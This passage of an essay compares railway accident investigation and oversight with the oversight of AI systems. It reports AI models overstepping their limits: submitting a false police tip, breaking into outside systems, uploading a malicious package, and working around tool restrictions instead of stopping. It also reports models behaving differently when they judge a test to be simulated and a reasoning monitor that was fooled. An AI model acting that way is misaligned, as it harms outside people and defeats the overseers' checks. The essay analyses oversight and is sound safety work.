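| NTSB | WMATA's handling of tests and bulletins | Recommendations for regular testing, reviews of recorded data and checks that staff follow bulletins |
| Families' lawsuits | WMATA and three suppliers | Compensation |
| LTA | Thales's software | Software changes, a test laboratory and temporary separation of the two systems |
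| EMSD | The contractor, and MTR's reliance on it | A ban on test trains until MTR had completed the remedies |
| WMATA, before the collision | Operators who stopped badly at platforms | At least one operator switched to manual driving |

None of the NTSB's 23 new recommendations after Fort Totten asked anyone to punish an employee. Fifteen went to WMATA.

The reform of safety oversight took longest. According to the FTA, federal law had barred it since 1964 from regulating the safety of the transit systems it funded, although federal safety rules covered aircraft, railroads and long-distance coaches. The NTSB had asked for stronger safety requirements for years without success. After the collision, Senator Barbara Mikulski proposed a measure that became part of MAP-21, a 2012 transport law. Progressive Railroading reported that it allowed the FTA to set safety requirements and withhold grants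 from agencies that did not make certain improvements. The nine deaths at Fort Totten probably did more to change the law than the NTSB's earlier arguments.

New powers did not immediately produce an effective local regulator. The FTA itself took over supervising Metrorail in October 2015 and verified 188 safety improvements before handing over to the new Washington Metrorail Safety Commission in March 2019, almost ten years after the collision (Mass Transit's *FTA transfers safety oversight of WMATA to WMSC* (2019)). The Tri-State Oversight Committee dissolved three months later (Virginia DRPT's *Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC)*). Its staff had once needed WMATA's permission to enter the railway. The new commission can order Metrorail to shut the railway down, according to its *Who We Are*.

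## What carries over to the oversight of AI systems

Engineers wrote down the rules that track circuits and CBTC computers follow, so investigators could usually compare what the equipment did with what its designers had intended. Developers train a learned model on examples instead of writing its rules, and it can get a new case wrong even when no part has broken. Driverless trains on open lines will depend on such models, as general-purpose AI systems already do.

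### Driverless trains on open lines

Driverless metros usually run in tunnels or behind fences, often with platform doors. Regional lines have level crossings, stray animals and fallen trees, and track circuits don't detect these hazards. According to *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), traditional automation alone cannot replace the driver on regional lines, and machine learning would have to take over tasks such as spotting obstacles. A learned model would interpret data from cameras on the train and perhaps from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

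*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) comes from safe.trAIn, a German project that is preparing the safety argument for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. The paper examines one component of that train, the track detector, which assigns each pixel in a camera image the value 1 if it belongs to the track and 0 otherwise.

A track circuit needs a healthy signal before it can report "clear", so most faults make it report "occupied". An obstacle detector reports an obstacle when it recognises one and otherwise reports nothing. Its output is therefore the same for an empty track as for a person it has failed to recognise, much as a missing speed restriction on the Cambrian line looked the same as no restriction. A dead camera is easy to detect, so the train can stop when one fails. But if the camera delivers a good image and the model misreads it, there is no hardware fault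 to trigger a stop.

Engineers can make some of these failures safe, for example by allowing full speed only while the track detector finds unbroken track for the whole stopping distance. A track pixel wrongly marked 0 would then slow the train, which is a right-side failure. A pixel wrongly marked 1 where somebody is standing would still be dangerous. The train would also slow for snow, sharp bends and anything else that hides the rails.

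The distances involved are long. At 0.88 metres per second per second, the full braking rate of the Talerddig train, a train stops from 160 km/h (44.4 metres per second) in

d = v²/2a = 44.4²/(2 × 0.88) ≈ 1,120 metres,

and from 100 km/h in about 440 metres. A driver who spots an obstacle at 800 metres, the distance Cogan and colleagues used in their experiment with cubes, cannot stop from 160 km/h either. A railway therefore has to decide whether the model must match a good driver or prevent every collision. The first target is much easier to meet, and the experiment's reaction times give engineers a measured human standard to compare with.

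### What a safety case for a learned detector can prove

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* sets out a method for building the safety case:

1. Engineers name a known weakness of learned models and explain why it matters for this train.
2. They break it down into goals.
3. From each goal they derive requirements that somebody can verify.
4. They apply measures that provide evidence for each requirement, and so argue that the weakness is absent.

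This procedure is more demanding than a general assurance that the model performs well, but it only covers the weaknesses listed at the start. WMATA could have followed the same steps for its track circuits and still missed pulsed oscillation, because nobody had thought to test for it.

A common safeguard is to add a second sensor, such as lidar alongside the camera. How much this helps depends on whether the two sensors fail in the same conditions. Suppose that one in 100 encounters with an obstacle happens in fog, and that fog affects both sensors equally.

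| | Clear weather | Fog | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses the obstacle | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 900 |
| Lidar misses the obstacle | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 900 |
| Both miss it | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10,000 |

Multiplying the two overall miss rates suggests that both sensors will miss about one obstacle in 830,000. The true rate in this example is about 80 times higher, and nearly all of these misses happen in fog. A safety case should therefore state the miss rate for each condition separately.

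Another measure is a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which compares each image with the training data and slows the train if the difference is large. In effect, this provides the safe default that the obstacle detector lacks. But it helps only if dangerous images also differ from the training data, and an image of a person in dark clothing at dusk may be similar to that data even though the software fails to recognise the person. If engineers make the unfamiliar-input detector more sensitive, the train makes more unnecessary stops.

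Finally, engineers can set a statistical target and test against it. If a model misses each obstacle with probability p, the chance of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below p, they need a run without a miss that is long enough to bring this chance down to 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system misses no more than one obstacle in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. A camera recording ten images a second produces 30,000 images in 50 minutes, but if they show the same few people on the same day, they count as only a handful of encounters. Real obstacles are too rare to provide enough encounters, so most of the evidence has to come from staged tests and simulation.

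Retraining the model weakens the evidence from earlier tests. *Towards a safe MLOps Process* sensibly calls for a process that continuously develops, verifies and assesses the model, but engineers who retrain four times a year and repeat the full test each time need 120,000 encounters a year. They could argue that most of the old results still hold after a small change, but at Fort Totten a routine change of power setting made a working track circuit miss almost every train.

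### A false police tip and 72 days of silence

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed a small but clear case of late detection. It had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted an invented witness account through the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the account mentioned someone "matching the description", although the website gave no description.

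The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Detection took 72 days and reporting took nine, so faster reporting alone would have made little difference.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic eventually found evidence of the false tip in its own test logs. WMATA's central computer likewise recorded failures to detect trains at Fort Totten for five days while nobody looked for them. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the department learned of it only from Anthropic. The spam filter kept false information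 from detectives, but it also removed the most likely chance for someone outside the company to notice the problem.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places the tip in one of four categories of behaviour and reports that all four had "minimal real-world impact" in the cases identified so far. The other three are running commands on a server through a software flaw, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and getting round the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. In most of the cases, the model could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence.

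Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, sign in to websites, open accounts, give out personal data or make destructive submissions. But according to the report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The ban on destructive submissions was a weak safeguard because it left room to argue about whether a false murder tip is destructive.

On railways, by contrast, the default is to stop. A train under ERTMS may move only where it has a movement authority. An AI developer can do something similar by listing the sites and actions an agent may use and blocking the rest. This would very probably have stopped the false tip, but it would also make the agent less useful, because much of an agent's value lies in handling pages that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic applied the strictest version to all its internal evaluations, turning off live internet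 access until it had confirmed that its monitoring could "reliably catch" such behaviour.

### Searching millions of records

Anthropic had disclosed more serious incidents earlier in 2026. In September it assessed four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each case, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

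The company looked for such cases in its transcripts, the logs of what a model read, wrote and did. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from runs in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set only in August, while gathering records for an outside investigator, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

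Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to show that the search rarely misses one. A search that caught each incident with probability 0.47, and so missed about half, would still catch all four about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴). The known incidents may also have shaped the search, which would make them easier to find than a new kind of incident.

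People could not have done this work by reading the transcripts. At one minute each, 481 million transcripts would take about eight million hours, or some 4,500 working years, and even the 9.2 million flagged ones would take about 85 working years. An AI developer has to let machines do most of the checking, so it matters a great deal whether the checking system can have the same faults as the system it checks.

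Anthropic tested its own monitors and found that one type, which reads the model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. The Cambrian signallers had the same problem, because their screen depended on the software it was meant to check. A monitor that judges a model's reasoning should also have separate evidence of what the model did and where, such as a record of network connections.

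The company's live monitors did better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes them as acting when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. They block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. This resembles automatic train protection and avoids the main weakness of WMATA's search for lost trains, which at first worked only on past records. The September assessment reports that the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But Anthropic built them after the incidents, so the result doesn't show how well they would catch unforeseen behaviour.

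### Tests that a system can recognise

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real, though it has since added such a test. The gap resembles the one in Hong Kong, where nobody had simulated the failure before MTR rehearsed it with trains.

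The comparison with railways starts to fail here, because a track circuit responds to a test wire in the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, while what a language model concludes about its situation from reading a test can change what it does. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 percent of the time. Whenever the newer models misbehaved, they had first stated that their surroundings were simulated. Since they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for a real network. The result might overstate the danger, if the models would hold back when they believed the harm was real, or understate it, since Mythos 5 made the same statement on the real internet and went ahead.

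Self-reports do not solve this problem. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, the model answered inconsistently, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. In July, the company had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's statements.

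AI systems are easier to investigate than trains in one respect. Nobody can rerun the collision at Fort Totten with a different operator, but Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the transcripts, changed the evidence they saw and observed what they did next. One unreleased research model had called off its attack after realising that the target was real, but in most of the reruns it continued the attack. A reader of the original transcript alone might have credited it with good judgement. Making the surroundings look more real barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous.

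In nine of 43 runs (21 percent) of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic ships with its public models were off, so the figure is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

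### Stopping, scope and change

Engineers can design nearly every fault in a train control system to stop the train, which is a safe state, though not a perfectly safe one, as Urda showed. An AI agent can often stop safely too. Ending a cybersecurity exercise, for example, harms nobody. But the agent needs a way to stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Designers applying the railway lesson would give every agent a simple way to abandon its task and make sure that training did not penalise using it.

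Stopping an AI system is harder when it is in wide use. If a developer switches off an agent that a hospital or bank relies on, staff have to take over at short notice a job they may no longer practise, as the Urda controllers had to. The agent may also be halfway through a task, with one account debited and the other not yet credited. Developers need to plan for these problems, as a railway should plan for degraded mode.

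Train protection also has few functions, so a failure means a train went too far or too fast. The EU could therefore set a tolerable rate of such failures for each part of ETCS. No comparable rate exists for "unintended actions" by a general-purpose model, because nobody can list the actions beforehand. Anthropic's four categories cover only what it found. A company can still set a rate for a narrow function, such as how often an agent makes a payment above its limit, and engineers can isolate that function from the rest of the system, as railways isolate ATP.

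Developers replace AI models much more often than railways replace train-control equipment. Metrorail's modules served for decades, long enough for Rosslyn's circuit to fail intermittently for 16 years. Anthropic's September assessment covers incidents with four different models and tests two newer ones. None of these models is likely to remain the latest for nearly long enough to collect a record of safe operation like the 710 million hours Short estimated for signalling. A developer can replace a faulty model everywhere in days, whereas WMATA needed years to remove its old modules, but a new fault in the replacement would spread just as quickly and widely.

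These differences weaken any claim that AI could earn trust the way signalling did, through long service and slow change, but they don't affect the case for reviewing one's own logs or for keeping a check independent of the system it checks.

### People who check AI output

Developers and regulators often respond to such problems by adding human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias when people use AI for highly automated tasks and for decisions, including medical diagnosis. The size and persistence of this bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether the person is held accountable for the result.

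*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine asked online workers to judge matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three of the nine tested experts on tasks from their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on suitable tasks. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check carefully.

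Incentive can't be the whole explanation, because the operator of train 112 at Fort Totten was doing her own job and had her life at stake. But she had about seven seconds, while a doctor or an editor checking AI output may have several minutes. The more hopeful results therefore apply best to experts with time to check, and provide little evidence about someone who watches an agent act at machine speed.

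*Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people judging the output of an AI that they knew was usually but not always right, as most users do today. It concludes that helping them meaningfully is hard. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research showing that interfaces that force users to think before accepting an answer reduce over-reliance, but users like them less than easier ones. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction will therefore tend to choose one with which users catch fewer errors. The same paper cites a finding that a more accurate AI does not automatically make the human and the AI more accurate together.

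*VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that can itself fail, because of workload, incomplete information or an approval step in the wrong place, and requires evaluating that control directly. Railways slowly reached the same conclusion about shunt tests. In the literature behind the framework, 80 percent of sources dealt with human interaction and governance, while 46 percent dealt with whether an agent used its tools validly and with authorisation.

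In principle, a manager can easily test a reviewer by planting known errors in the work to be reviewed. If the reviewer catches 14 of 20 errors planted in a month's output, the estimated catch rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 46 to 88 percent. Most organisations lack even this rough an estimate for their reviewers. The estimate would be too high if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, or if planting them made the reviewer more alert than usual.

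### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns part of this research into law. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The Act also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of this "tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

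Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, automation bias, which gives inspectors something to ask about. But making overseers aware of the bias is a weak remedy. Research on complacency found that automation bias persists despite training and instructions, and the operators at Joo Koon received much the same advice after the collision. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A company could meet the awareness requirement with a slide in a training course, although a strict regulator could cite the word "effectively" to ask for results like those from tests with planted errors.

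The duty does not apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies therefore have time to measure how well their overseers perform before anyone can require it.

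*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the usual models of oversight assume a classifier that gives its output to a person. That person can reject a wrong diagnosis before acting on it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false tip, however, the action was complete before anyone could have read about it. People overseeing agents therefore have to either approve an action beforehand or review it immediately afterwards, in time to undo it.

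### An accident investigator for AI

In 2017 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB. Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Whether an AI version would work depends on details that the rail cases help to settle.

An investigator of AI incidents would first have to learn that one had happened. A train collision is public within minutes, but nobody knew about the false tip for 72 days, and then only the company did. Unless the law required developers to report incidents, an investigator would see only what they chose to disclose. The requirement would need a threshold, because a developer that runs hundreds of millions of test sessions could otherwise send the agency more trivial reports than it could handle. A sensible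 threshold might be any unauthorised action against an outside system, whether or not it did harm.

An investigator would need access to more than transcripts. The most revealing evidence in Anthropic's assessment came from rerunning the models, so the investigator would need the exact version involved, or supervised use of it. A developer would have to keep old versions for some years and preserve the logs. On the Cambrian line, staff overwrote one of the most useful records while trying to restore the service.

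Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, is the closest to such an inquiry so far. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information. This access is generous, and preparing for it had already exposed the fourth incident. But it depends on a contract, which a developer with more to hide could decline to sign. The first term lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

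Staff also need protection to speak frankly to investigators. US law keeps NTSB reports out of civil actions for damages, and at Urda a controller facing a criminal inquiry refused to talk to the accident investigators. An AI law could protect what employees tell the investigator while still letting courts examine the logs and models. If it protected the logs as well, a company could use an investigation to keep evidence from the people it had harmed.

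The hardest question is whether anyone acts on the findings. After a mid-air collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, the NTSB issued safety recommendations. In September 2026 it rated the Federal Aviation Administration's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations as "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had not agreed to require a system that, according to the NTSB, could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

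Aviation has a regulator that can turn a recommendation into a rule. In a country with no such regulator for AI, a body that investigates AI incidents would address its recommendations to developers, as the NTSB did with WMATA when the FTA had no authority over safety. The body would still be worth having, because its published findings would give courts, customers and legislators a better account than the company's own. But the powers to investigate and to compel belong in separate bodies, and the one that can compel may take longer to create, as it did in Washington, where a commission that could order trains to stop came almost ten years after the Fort Totten accident.
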